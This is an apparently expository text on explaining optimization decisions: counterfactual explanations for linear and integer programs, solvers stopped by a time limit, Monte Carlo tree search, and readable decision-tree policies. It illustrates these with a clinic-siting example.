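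The idea comes from machine learning, where the usual example is a bank telling a rejected applicant how much more income would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations for Discrete Optimization* (Korikov, 2022) applies it to decisions made by an optimizer. In its example, a bank with a limited sum to lend picks the customers who will bring in the most interest. It turns down a customer who could safely pay $50,000 over the life of the loan. She would have been accepted if she could safely pay $75,000, which the bank estimates would require a yearly income of $60,000 instead of $40,000.

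### What the question leaves open

Computing such an answer first requires specifying three things, which Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) make explicit in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*. The *changeable data* are the numbers that the explanation may alter, with limits on how far each can move. The *desired solutions* are the plans that would satisfy the person asking, here every plan with $x_W = 1$. The *distance* measures how far a changed problem is from the original, for example by adding up the absolute changes to all the numbers.

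None of this is in the optimization model. Residents who can dispute only their own figures would let West's forecast and cost change, while the finance office would also let the budget change.

### Is a tie enough?

Suppose only West's forecast may change. At 10 thousand visits, West and East tie with North and East at 17 thousand. At 11 thousand, West and East win outright with 18 thousand. Kurtz and colleagues have a name for each case, and for a third one that does not require the desired plan to be optimal at all:

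| Kind | What has to be true after the change | West's forecast (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one optimal plan is a desired one | 9 → 10 |
| Strong | Every optimal plan is a desired one | 9 → 11 |
| Relative | Some feasible plan is a desired one and its value is good enough | No change, if 6% fewer visits are acceptable |

The figure of 11 depends partly on counting visits in whole thousands. Any forecast above 10 thousand makes West and East the only optimal plan, so 10,001 visits would be enough. If fractions are allowed, there is no smallest number that works.

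The relative kind measures "good enough" against the original optimum. If the authority accepts a loss of 6%, the threshold is 15.98 thousand visits. West and East already bring 16 thousand, so no figure has to change, and the authority only has to be willing to give up 1,000 visits. If it accepted a loss of only 5%, the threshold would be 16.15 thousand, and West's forecast would have to rise to 9.15 thousand.

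Every strong counterfactual is also weak, and the two are the same when the changed problem has only one optimal plan. For example, if West's cost fell from 6 to 5, North and West would fit the budget and become the best plan, with 19 thousand visits, without first tying with another plan.

Two solver runs with the new data are enough to tell whether a counterfactual is weak or strong. The first run requires a clinic in West, and the second forbids one. The counterfactual is weak if the first run's objective value is at least as good as the second's, and strong if it is strictly better.

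The distinction matters most to people who will act on the answer. Kurtz and colleagues show this with a small diet problem based on data from food aid to Syria. A buyer must meet minimum amounts of energy, protein and fat at the lowest cost, and two suppliers offer beans, rice and wheat. The cheapest basket is 1,750 grams of wheat from Supplier 1. Supplier 2 asks what smallest change in her prices would make the buyer purchase at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice from her.

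The relative answer, which allows no increase in total cost, is to cut her price for wheat from 500 to 29.1 per 100 grams. The buyer could then take the beans and rice at full price, fill the rest of the basket with the cheap wheat, and pay no more than before. But buying only the wheat costs even less, and the solver returned that basket. The weak answer is to cut beans from 1,434 to 150 and rice from 1,336 to 75. The fat requirement decides the basket, and at those prices all three foods cost 150 per gram of fat, so the buyer has no reason to prefer one over another. The solver's answer was still to buy wheat from Supplier 1.

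Both answers are correct by their own definitions. A supplier who followed either would have cut prices by about 90% or more and sold no beans or rice. (The search for a strong counterfactual found nothing in two hours.)

An agent that gives a weak answer should therefore also say how ties are broken. Under the rule "prefer the plan that reaches more people with no other clinic", a forecast of 10 thousand would be enough for West to be chosen.

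### Why more money might not bring a clinic

With a budget of 11, the solver opens North and West, so raising the budget from 10 to 11 is a strong counterfactual. Telling the residents that "more money would get you a clinic" would be false as a general claim, because in the earlier table of budgets, West loses its clinic again at 12 and gets it back only at 14.

A counterfactual describes one changed problem, but readers will extend it to others. This is sometimes safe. For example, a higher forecast or lower cost for West helps only the plans that include West. Once the optimizer chooses one of those plans, further changes in the same direction cannot make it switch to a plan without West.

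A larger budget gives no such guarantee, because it makes other plans affordable too. Changes to other sites don't guarantee it either. If North cost 4 instead of 5, North and West would fit the budget, and West would get a clinic. At 3, North, East and South would also fit, and West would lose its clinic. At 7, North and East together would be too expensive, and West would get a clinic along with East.

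The relative definition hides this problem. At a budget of 12 or 13, North and West would still bring 19 thousand visits, more than the original 17 thousand, so both budgets count as relative counterfactuals even though the solver would return a different plan. The finance office needs to know all the budgets at which West has a clinic, which are those from 11 up to but not including 12, and those from 14 upward.

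### Changing only the objective

Counterfactuals are easiest to find when only the objective may change, since the set of feasible plans then stays the same. Korikov proves a particularly simple rule for a yes-or-no option whose own coefficient is the only changeable number:

$$\text{new coefficient} = \text{old coefficient} + \text{loss from forcing the option into the plan}.$$

West's coefficient must rise from 9 to 10 for the best plan with West to tie the best plan without it. Raising the coefficient by $t$ adds $t$ to the value of every plan that includes West and leaves the others unchanged. The best plan with West is worth 16 and the best without it 17, so they tie at $t = 1$. An agent that has already computed how much a foil lowers the best achievable value can therefore give a weak counterfactual without further optimization.

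The rule needs adjusting for variables that take more than two values, because changing the coefficient then affects different plans by different amounts. Korikov shows that there is still a single threshold and finds it by binary search. In his example, a customer whose order will arrive in 14 days asks why it will not come within a week. The delivery company minimizes waiting times weighted by priority, and the order would have arrived in time with a priority of 3 instead of 1. Nobody outside the company knows what a priority of 3 means, so the explanation has to use the shipping price. The customer would have needed to pay $100 for express shipping instead of $30 for standard.

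When several coefficients may change, the task resembles *inverse optimization*, which takes a complete plan and looks for the nearest objective that would make it optimal. (Researchers also use it to infer what people want from the plans they prefer.) A counterfactual question is less specific, since West's residents have not said what should happen at the other three sites. A common method handles this by collecting rival plans as it goes:

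1. Find the objective nearest to the original one under which some desired plan is at least as good as every rival found so far.
2. Solve the original problem with this objective.
3. If the solver returns a better plan, add it to the rivals and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

For a clinic in West, the first pass changes nothing and finds a rival plan, North and East. The second pass can raise West's forecast to 10, which produces a tie with that rival, and no other plan does better.

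Some requests have no useful answer. For example, no set of positive forecasts makes it optimal to open nothing. Setting every forecast to zero makes opening nothing optimal, but only because every plan then scores zero, so the changeable data need limits that exclude this case.

In other cases nothing has to change, because a desired plan was already tied for first. Korikov points out that the value of this information depends on who receives it. A driver who learns that a favorite route is as good as the suggested one can take it, but a loan applicant in the same position learns only that she lost an arbitrary tie-break.

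### The general problem for linear programs

If costs, requirements and limits may change too, the feasible plans change with them. For linear programs, duality still lets us write the search for the smallest change as one optimization problem.

Take a linear program that minimizes $c^Tx$ subject to $Ax \ge b$ and $x \ge 0$. As with the price on the clinics' budget, any prices $y \ge 0$ with $A^Ty \le c$ prove a bound: no feasible plan costs less than $b^Ty$. By strong duality, a feasible plan is optimal exactly when some such prices give $c^Tx \le b^Ty$. Kurtz and colleagues can therefore replace the words "$x$ is optimal" with inequalities. With hats for the original data, $\delta$ for the distance, $\mathcal{H}$ for the changeable data and $\mathcal{D}$ for the desired solutions, the nearest weak counterfactual solves

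$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \delta\big((c,A,b),(\hat c,\hat A,\hat b)\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & c^Tx \le b^Ty,\quad A^Ty \le c,\quad Ax \ge b,\\
& x \in \mathcal{D},\quad (c,A,b)\in\mathcal{H},\quad x,y\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

$c$, $A$ and $b$ are known in an ordinary linear program but unknown here, so $c^Tx$, $b^Ty$, $Ax$ and $A^Ty$ all multiply one unknown by another. Constraints with such products are called *bilinear*, and they are much harder to solve than linear ones. The strong version is also bilinear and has many more variables.

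Kurtz and colleagues use small examples to show what can go wrong. The first is to minimize $x$ subject to $ax = a$ and $x \ge 0$, where $a$ is currently 0. The constraint is then $0 = 0$, so the best solution is $x = 0$. Suppose someone wants $x$ to be at least 1. Any positive $a$, however small, forces $x = 1$, but $a = 0$ does not. The set of counterfactuals is therefore open at zero, and there is no smallest change.

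In the second example, the feasible points form a diamond with corners at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the objective is to maximize $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$. The original problem has $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$, so the right-hand corner is optimal. The desired solutions have $x_1$ between −0.5 and 0.5. If we keep $c_1$ at 1, the top corner is optimal when $c_2$ is at least 1, and the bottom corner when $c_2$ is at most −1. The counterfactuals therefore form two separate sets, with the original problem halfway between them. A search that starts in one set and improves step by step will never find the other. The budgets that give West a clinic are disconnected in the same way.

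Open sets also cause trouble in practice. When Kurtz and colleagues changed Gurobi's accuracy settings or turned off its presolve step, they sometimes got very different answers, some of which failed the check for being a counterfactual.

#### Why the relative kind is easy

A weak or strong counterfactual has to rule out every better plan. A relative one needs only a single plan that is good enough, so the prices $y$ disappear and the conditions shrink to

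$$c^Tx \le \alpha\,\hat c^T\hat x,\qquad Ax \ge b,\qquad x\in\mathcal{D},\qquad (c,A,b)\in\mathcal{H},\qquad x\ge 0,$$

where $\hat c^T\hat x$ is the original best cost and $\alpha$ says how much of it is acceptable. There are still products of unknowns, but a change of variables removes them. In the diet problem, instead of choosing a price per 100 grams and an amount, choose the amount $x_j$ and the total spending on that food, $w_j = c_jx_j$. Do the same for nutrients, with $u_{ij} = a_{ij}x_j$ as the total amount of nutrient $i$ that food $j$ supplies. The cost limit and the nutrient requirements are now simple sums. A rule such as "the price must be between 100 and 200" becomes "the spending must be between 100 and 200 times the amount", which is linear. Dividing at the end recovers the price.

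This substitution works if amounts cannot be negative and each food's data can vary independently of the other foods', within bounded and convex limits. It fails for weak counterfactuals because the unknown $a_{ij}$ then appears in two products, one with the food's amount and one with the price $y_i$, and no single substitution removes both.

The distance has to survive the substitution as well. One version that does so multiplies each food's change by the amount in the new plan, so it counts a change to a barely used food as small. In tests on NETLIB, a standard library of linear programs, this turned the relative problem into another linear program. For the largest ones, with ten changeable columns, it took about 5 seconds on average, compared with 203 seconds for the bilinear version and 17 seconds for the original problem. (The two versions minimize different distances, so their answers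 can differ.)

By contrast, on the full diet problem with five suppliers, all the searches for weak counterfactuals hit the one-hour limit once nutrient values could change along with prices. Relative counterfactuals are worth computing because they are fast, but speed is not a good reason to give one to someone who asks what the solver would do. They suit a decision maker better, since an authority told "you could open West for 6% fewer visits" can act on that directly.

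### When decisions are yes-or-no

Duality no longer helps with the clinics. The lowest bound obtainable from prices is 18⅔ thousand visits, and no real plan has that value, so the condition that the plan's value equals the bound can never hold. The problem therefore still has two levels, with an outer search that picks the data and an inner solver that finds the best plan for each choice. Ties in the inner problem go in favor of the person asking in the weak version and against them in the strong version.

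Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* how much harder this is than ordinary planning. The class NP consists of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, such as whether some plan worth 17 thousand visits fits the budget. Checking that a certain change would give West a clinic is itself a hard problem, because it means showing that *no* plan without West does better. Asking whether such a change exists therefore has the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, something holds?" Questions of this form belong to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, written $\Sigma_2^p$, which most computer scientists believe is strictly harder than NP.

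Engelhardt and colleagues prove that deciding whether any weak or strong counterfactual exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in $\Sigma_2^p$. This holds even if every decision is yes-or-no and only one constraint can change. Their proof starts from a known $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem in which a saboteur removes up to $k$ items, and a player then packs a knapsack as valuably as possible from the rest. The problem is to decide whether the saboteur can keep the knapsack's value below a target. Adding the knapsack's full capacity to an item's weight has the same effect as removing the item. In the corresponding counterfactual problem, up to $k$ items can have their weights changed this way, and the desired solutions are those worth less than the target. A counterfactual then exists exactly when the sabotage can succeed.

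Some questions can still be easy despite the worst-case result. If only the budget may change, and only in whole units, the agent can try budgets starting with those closest to the current one, solving the problem twice for each, once with West required and once without. With a budget of 9, the best plan is worth 17 but the best plan that includes West is worth 14, so 9 is not a counterfactual. With a budget of 11, both are worth 19, so 11 is a counterfactual and the search ends.

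If all the costs may change, there are too many combinations to try. Engelhardt and colleagues go through the possible values of the final plan instead. For each value, they look for the smallest change in the constraint that makes some desired plan of that value feasible and every better plan infeasible. With whole-number costs, a fixed budget of 10 and the best values first, the search for a clinic in West goes like this:

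| Target (thousand visits) | Plan | Smallest total change in costs |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | All four | 8 |
| 26 | North + East + West | 5 |
| 24 | North + South + West | 4 |
| 21 | East + South + West | 3 |
| 19 | North + West | 1 |

The next plan with West is West and East, worth 16. To make it the best, the new costs would have to push North and East over budget, which takes a change of at least 2. That is more than 1, and plans worth less would require ruling out even more alternatives, so the search can stop. The smallest change is to cut the cost of either West or North by 1. Ruling out the rest of the list this way more than halved the number of steps in the tests.

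The tests used 960 questions about knapsack-type problems with 10 to 40 items, in which a solver must cover a demand at the lowest cost. Each weight could change by up to 5%. With ten hours per question, the method found the smallest change for 668, found that no counterfactual existed for 250, and ran out of time on 42, all with 30 or 40 items. A health authority with 40 candidate sites might therefore get an exact answer within a few hours or not get one at all.

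Size matters less if the problem is otherwise easy to solve and few numbers are allowed to change. The same approach found counterfactuals for 22 of 44 routing problems with 45 to 262 locations, taking 15 seconds on average and 63 at most. Five of the 22 needed no change.

### A faster search that can miss

Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, present a method that does not guarantee finding the smallest change. It relies on the shape of the set of counterfactuals. With the objective fixed, the best plan depends only on which plans are feasible, so it can change only where some plan becomes feasible or infeasible. For example, West gains or loses its clinic at budgets of 11, 12 and 14, which are the exact costs of clinics in North and West; in North, East and South; and in North, South and West, respectively.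 They prove that, under mild conditions, the nearest counterfactual lies on such a boundary, or just beside it if the set of counterfactuals is open.

Their heuristic has four steps:

1. Draw random versions of the data around the original and widen the range until at least one of them is a counterfactual. The solver checks each version with and without the desired property.
2. Train a decision tree to tell counterfactuals from other versions. Each question in the tree asks whether a particular plan is feasible under the new data.
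3. For each branch that the tree marks as promising, calculate the closest point to the original data.
4. Check these points with the solver and move the successful ones as close to the original as they can go.

They compared the heuristic with the exact method of Engelhardt and colleagues on 159 of the knapsack-type questions. On the 125 for which both found an answer, the heuristic's median distance was 37, against 36 for the exact method, and its median time was 21 seconds, against 989. Random sampling alone gave a median distance of 77, so the tree and the final adjustments roughly halved the distance. The comparison slightly favors the heuristic, which could use fractional data while the exact method was limited to whole numbers.

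The heuristic missed 13 counterfactuals that the exact method found, but found two that the exact method missed. It can also handle changes to many constraints at once. On 100 questions about opening or closing a facility, with up to 50 possible sites and 50 customers, it found an answer for 82. No exact method can handle these problems yet, so nobody knows how close those answers are to the smallest possible changes.

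A heuristic search can miss a change that would alter the decision. If the search finds no change that would give West a clinic, the agent may tell West's residents that it did not find one, but not that none exists.

### Small by whose measure?

All of these methods minimize a distance, and the choice of distance can decide the answer. In the clinic problem, at least five single changes would put West into an optimal plan:

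| Change | As a percentage | Best plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Budget from 10 to 11 | 10% | North + West |
| North's forecast from 10 to 9 | 10% | Tie: North + East, West + East |
| West's forecast from 9 to 10 | 11% | Tie: North + East, West + East |
| West's cost from 6 to 5 | 17% | North + West |
| North's cost from 5 to 4 | 20% | North + West |

In raw numbers, the changes are all equally small, but only because the table's units equate 1 thousand visits with 1 unit of budget. In percentages, the changes to the budget and North's forecast are the smallest, and the changes to the two costs are the largest. If the distance is instead the largest single change, the best answer is to raise the budget and cut the costs of North and West, each by a third of a unit. Each change is small, but together they involve three different people. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to alter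 only a few numbers, which makes the answer easier to explain and act on.

Limits on the changeable data matter at least as much. In the full diet problem, three of the five suppliers do not sell wheat, and the data record this as a placeholder price of 1,000,000. The program could not distinguish the placeholder from a real price, so when one of these suppliers asked how to sell both beans and wheat, the relative answer was to lower its wheat price to 1, even though it has no wheat to sell.

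Other limits depend on who is asking. West's residents can offer a cheaper building or dispute a forecast, but they can't change either for North. Korikov notes that an answer given to a patient waiting for surgery could reveal other patients' priority levels and so their medical condition. But a reviewer looking for errors needs to be able to change every number that could be wrong, even if no one could change it in reality.

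#### Changing everything except the thing in question

The smallest change may not involve the option the person asked about. In a ten-item example from Engelhardt and colleagues, the solver picks items 1, 2 and 7 to cover a demand of 2,358. The smallest change that puts item 0 in every optimal plan reduces the weights of the three chosen items by 9, 5 and 30, and leaves item 0 as it was.

The three chosen items have a total weight of 2,401, which is 43 more than the demand. Reducing their total weight by 44 makes that plan fall just short, and how the reduction is divided among them determines which plan replaces it. The smallest change for items 4, 5 and 6 is also 44 in total, for the same reason. If item 0 were a town and the weights were clinic capacities, its residents would learn that they would have had a clinic if three other towns' clinics had been slightly smaller. This explanation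 is accurate and shows how narrowly the chosen plan meets the demand, but the residents can't act on it. Allowing changes only to item 0's own numbers would give a more useful answer, though the change needed would be larger, or no change would work.

#### Numbers that move together

A counterfactual that changes one number assumes that the others stay the same. Suppose West's residents are told that they would get a clinic if theirs cost 5 instead of 6, and the next year building costs fall by a sixth. West's clinic now costs 5, but the clinics in North, East and South now cost exactly 10 together and bring 22 thousand visits, so West still doesn't get one. The explanation was true when the authority gave it, but the residents had no reason to expect this outcome.

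The smallest change to a forecast that would alter the plan also depends on why the forecast is wrong. If West's forecast is too low because the method underestimates every site by the same percentage, correcting all the forecasts won't change the plan. If it is too low because the method assigned some of West's patients to North, the error needs to be only half as large as it would if only West's forecast were wrong. Moving 500 visits from North to West produces a tie at 16.5 thousand, because one plan loses 500 visits and the other gains 500.

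One remedy is to look for changes in the information used to predict the data. In *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023) study systems that use machine learning to judge which past situations resemble the present one, then choose the plan that would have done best in those situations. They call the inputs to the first step, such as the weather or the time of day, the *context*, and they look for a context in which an alternative plan would have been better. Since all the predicted numbers come from the same context, they change together in a way that the past data support.

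In their main example, a system plans a drive across downtown Los Angeles using Uber's travel-time records. It recommends a northern route, while a delivery company prefers a southern one. The smallest change that would make the southern route optimal is changing the time of day from midday to morning, with temperature, wind, rain, visibility, day and month staying the same. A dispatcher can understand this at once, unlike a list of new travel times for the network's 93 road segments.

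Forel and colleagues distinguish *relative* explanations, under which the alternative beats the present plan, from *absolute* ones, under which it beats every plan. (Kurtz and colleagues use "relative" differently, for a comparison with the original optimum.) To find an absolute explanation, their program finds the nearest relative one and checks whether some third plan is better still. If so, it excludes that part of the context and tries again. For the Los Angeles routes, both kinds gave the same answer, the relative in 43 seconds and the absolute in 63. No explanation exists if the alternative did worse than the present plan in every past situation on record, because no context can then make it look better.

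These explanations depend on the predictor as well as the optimization model. "The southern route would be best in the morning" is based on what the predictor learned from past trips, so if the predictor is wrong about the roads, the explanation is too. For the clinics, the context might be the population and bus routes around each site. A new bus line to West could both raise West's forecast and lower North's, and the residents could find out whether that would be enough to change the decision before they spend a year arguing about the cost of the building.

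## Explaining a search that stops without a proof

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations compare a plan with the best one, but often nobody knows which plan is best. A solver can run out of time on a large problem, and some methods are not designed to prove that a plan is the best.

Suppose the agent's time limit runs out just after the solver has solved the first relaxation. A quick heuristic has already found one real plan, West and East, so the solver returns that plan and its value of 16, along with a bound of 18⅔ and a status indicating that time ran out. The agent opens clinics in West and East, and North's residents ask why they have none.

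The plan leaves out North because the search had not found a better plan that included it when it stopped. A language model could easily write instead that North was too expensive, or that West and East serve more people. Both claims are false, since North and East together cost 9 and bring 17 thousand visits.

According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the answer to "why not this plan?" should let the questioner verify either that the algorithm does not produce that plan or that the plan is no better than the chosen one. When a solver finishes, both are true of any plan it passes over. After a stopped run, the algorithm has not produced North and East, but that plan is better than the chosen one.

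The decision also depends on the search itself. Another second of computing could have given North a clinic, so a faithful explanation has to mention the time limit.

### Asking the question can improve the plan

If the agent adds the constraint $x_N = 1$ and solves again, it gets North and East, with 17 thousand visits. The foil is better than the original plan, though it was expected to be worse. The agent should report this and, if nobody has started building, switch plans.

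The second run can hit the time limit too. Each run then gives a value and a bound. If the original run found a plan worth $z$ with bound $u$, and the run with the foil found one worth $z_f$ with bound $u_f$, then

$$\max(0,\; z - u_f) \;\le\; \text{cost of the foil} \;\le\; u - z_f.$$

Suppose South's residents ask why they have no clinic, and the run with South open stops with a plan for North and South worth 15 thousand visits and an upper bound of 18.5 thousand. Requiring a clinic in South then reduces visits by between 0 and 3⅔ thousand, so the agent can't yet tell them that including South makes the plan worse. It can give a more definite answer about opening South and West together. The relaxation with both open is worth exactly 16 thousand visits, so no plan that includes both beats the current one, whatever the best plan turns out to be.

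A time limit can even reverse which of two methods finds the better solution. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) compared two programs that each picked two routes across a street grid. One could assign each traffic scenario to either route, while the other had to assign scenarios by a simple yes-or-no rule. Every solution available to the restricted program was also available to the unrestricted one. But with equal computing time, the restricted program found better routes for the scenarios used to choose them, because the unrestricted program ran out of time.

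With a budget of 11, an agent that skips the solver and funds sites in order of visits per unit of cost misses the best plan, which is to fund North and West. If West's residents ask why their site was not funded, the agent can explain that the rule reached West last, when only 2 units of the budget remained, and West costs 6. This explanation is faithful because the rule's steps decided the outcome, but it does not show that West was the worse choice.

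### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses

*Monte Carlo tree search* is a method for choosing the next move when more moves will follow. It builds a tree of possible sequences of moves and evaluates each move by simulating what follows, often at random. The Go program AlphaGo made it famous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes versions in which each move is a step in a language model's reasoning.

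The search repeats four steps, which *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015) sets out for board games:

1. **Selection.** Start from the present situation and follow the highest-scoring moves down to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add a move that the search has not tried there.
3. **Simulation.** Play random moves to the end and record the result.
4. **Backpropagation.** Go back up the path, updating the average result of each move and its *visit count*, the number of times the search has tried it. (Visit counts have nothing to do with patient visits.)

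The most common score, called UCT, is

$$\text{average result} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the move's visit count, $N$ is the number of tries at that point in the tree, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with few tries. As *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) explains, the tree grows unevenly, because the search puts more effort into whatever looks promising so far.

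Suppose the authority opens one clinic at a time and uses this method to choose the first. The search tries each site once as the first clinic, each time adding random sites until nothing more fits the budget. It follows North with South (15 thousand visits), East with South (12), South with West (14), and West with East (16). West has the highest result, so with $c = 1$ the next two tries also start with West, and the search adds East in one and South in the other.

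| First clinic | Times tried | Average result (thousand visits) | Best plan that starts this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| East | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| South | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| West | 3 | 15.33 | 16 |

If the search stops here, the agent opens West. The visit counts support saying that half of the tries went to West, but not that the search examined East and found it worse. East is as good a start as North, but the search tried it only once. That try happened to continue badly, and the low score kept the search from trying East again.

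The value estimate of 15.33 thousand visits is an average over good and bad continuations. No plan brings that number of visits, so the agent should not present it as a forecast. The tree contains nothing about the best plan, which is to open East and then North, so the agent can't use the tree to support any claim about that plan.

On the seventh try, North finally has the higher score, 16.34 to West's 16.11. If East comes next, the result is 17, and North's average rises to 16 over two tries. North now has the highest average, but West still has the most tries. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) lists several rules for the final choice, including the highest average, the most tries, and the best lower confidence bound. An explanation has to include the rule used, because here choosing by highest average would open North, while choosing by most tries would open West.

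#### Why more tries may not settle it

UCT converges on the best move given unlimited time, but it can take impractically long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) constructs a tree in which the best path earns a reward of 1 and leaving it early earns nearly as much. Leaving it later earns less and less, so the search at first rates the best path poorly. The time needed to find that path grows like a tower of exponentials, with one fewer exponential than the depth of the tree. At a depth of five, the tower is a number with more than a million digits.

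The score was also designed for a different kind of problem, such as choosing between slot machines, where every pull costs money. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) argues that only the final choice matters in planning, so trying the leading move repeatedly is of little use. A move's visit count may therefore be high partly because the formula favors the leading move.

When a language model guides the search, there is another reason for low counts. In the version that the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives, the exploration term is

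$$c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where $P$ is the probability the language model assigned to that step beforehand. Between two untried steps, one with a probability of 50% gets fifty times the bonus of one with 1%. If the search never tried the second step, the true explanation may be that the language model thought it unlikely, before any playout had tested it.

### Extending the tree before answering

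People tend to ask about moves the search neglected, which are the ones with the least evidence. An, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, turn a user's question into logical statements and check them against the tree. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object that experts have to redesign such templates whenever the problem changes. Their framework has a language model read the saved tree instead:

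1. The planner saves the whole tree at each decision.
2. The language model works out the type of question and which situation, move or path it concerns.
3. A detector checks whether the tree has enough evidence to answer.
4. If not, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point, without starting again from the top.
5. The language model writes an answer from the statistics.

They tested it on FrozenLake, a small game in which a character crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. On 21 handwritten questions, the language model identified the situation correctly 20 times but the move only 15 times. The detector was right all 21 times, but it is a set of rules with a human involved, so its score is weak evidence of how an automatic detector would do. Fifteen of the final answers mentioned all the evidence they should have.

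An answer can mention the evidence and still explain the decision poorly, as their sample answer shows. Asked why the character went left, the system correctly reported that Left had the best average, −0.733 over 363 tries, against −0.761 for Right and −0.789 for Down. It then gave Down's risk as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. Left's risk was 58.4%, so the lower figure would make Down safer than Left, even though the answer gives risk as a reason for rejecting Down. The answer also doesn't consider whether there were enough tries to distinguish between averages this close.

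Step 4 is still the right idea, provided the answer distinguishes new evidence from old. If someone asks the authority's agent "why not East first?", a few more tries will probably find East and North. The agent can then truthfully say that East would have been a better start than West. If the new tries go badly for East, the agent still can't say it rejected East for that reason, because it didn't have those results when it chose.

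### More data from the search

*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) looks for extra evidence in add-ons that many programs already use to improve their search. One add-on records a move's average result across positions, and another does the same for pairs of moves. GRAVE scores a move by the results of the playouts that include it, even if it was played later in them. Score bounds track the best and worst results still possible in each branch.

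Score bounds are the most useful of these for explanation because they can prove what would otherwise be only an estimate. In one position of the board game Breakthrough, the program had tried the chosen move only 204 times, but the bounds showed that it wins in two turns. The averages add context. In another position, the program could report that its move was by far the best available, although three other moves do better in general.

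The wording can still sound more certain than the data justify. In a position from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the system described 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses. The search had run 4,671 iterations, but 1,111 of them tried the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others. One of the moves described as a likely loss had been tried five times. The system also reported that 95 moves had a higher estimated chance of winning than the chosen one, and that GRAVE's scores had influenced the choice. This is more informative than the labels because it shows a player that the program did not simply pick the move with the highest estimate.

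### Changing the scene and running it again

For some agents, rerunning the situation is easier than reading the search tree. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that does this for simulated traffic in which some vehicles plan with Monte Carlo tree search. A language model can remove or add a vehicle, make one act differently, or query what one was doing at a given time. It drafts an explanation after each run and may continue for up to ten rounds.

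In one scenario, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. In the reruns, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane if vehicle 1 was absent or did not merge. Changing vehicle 1's behavior changed the decision, so it meets the test for a reason. If the planner is randomized, though, the unchanged scene should also be rerun several times. If vehicle 0 sometimes stays in its lane anyway, one rerun without vehicle 1 is only weak evidence that vehicle 1 caused the move.

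The researchers tested five language models on ten scenarios, with another language model, Claude 3.5, as the judge. AXIS raised the judge's correctness score for all five, by 0.23 to 0.64 on a five-point scale. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the researchers used the judge's own ratings to pick the best draft from all the rounds and reported its score, while the models without AXIS got one attempt.

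The judge also had to predict each vehicle's next action. With AXIS, its accuracy rose for two models and fell for three, and for two of those it was below the 53% it reached with no explanation. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they are still a reason to doubt that a more correct-sounding explanation always helps someone predict the system.

### Deciding by a rule people can read

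A stopped search is hard to explain, which raises the question of whether it should make the decision. Goerigk and Hartisch distinguish *explainable* methods, whose results somebody can justify afterwards, from *interpretable* ones, whose results people can work out themselves by applying an easy rule to the case. They propose a small decision tree in which people answer a few yes-or-no questions to reach a ready-made solution.

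In their example, a manager has to pick two of five projects as cheaply as possible, and the costs keep changing. The rule asks only whether project 2 costs more than 5.5 and whether project 3 costs more than 6:

| | Project 3 costs more than 6 | Project 3 costs 6 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 2 costs more than 5.5** | Pick 1 and 5 | Pick 3 and 5 |
| **Project 2 costs 5.5 or less** | Pick 2 and 5 | Pick 2 and 3 |

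The rule picks the cheapest pair in six of the ten cost scenarios used to build it. Its choices cost 63 in total across all ten, compared with 53 for perfect choices.

Their abstract says that requiring interpretability can make solutions only very slightly worse. In tests on artificial street grids, trees with four routes did about three percentage points worse on new scenarios than a free choice among four routes. That comparison leaves out any loss from being limited to four routes. On real traffic data from Chicago, they used a scale from 0% for always taking one fixed route to 100% for taking the best route every time. The four-route trees reached 17.6% on unseen data, and only 2.7% if the questions could concern just the day and time. A rule like "Before 7 a.m., take this road" is easy to follow, but traffic is too erratic for it to help much.

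Trees that give looser instructions do better. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) uses trees that end in a list of districts to drive through and leave the choice of streets to the driver. On unseen artificial traffic scenarios for the same Chicago network, these trees scored 0.86 on a similar scale, compared with 0.40 for trees that prescribe the whole route. The test assumed that drivers always find the best route through the listed districts. If they need a solver for that, the choice of streets again needs explaining.

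How much performance is lost by using a readable policy varies by field. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a company decides which customers to send mail to. A readable policy with three clauses earned $2.80 per person, 23 cents (7.5%) less than a neural network's policy, and the difference was not statistically significant.

When the search won't finish, these losses overstate how much worse a readable rule is, because they compare it with an optimum that the agent may not reach either. The fair comparison is with the solution the search has when it stops, and the street-grid experiment shows that a readable rule can do better than that.

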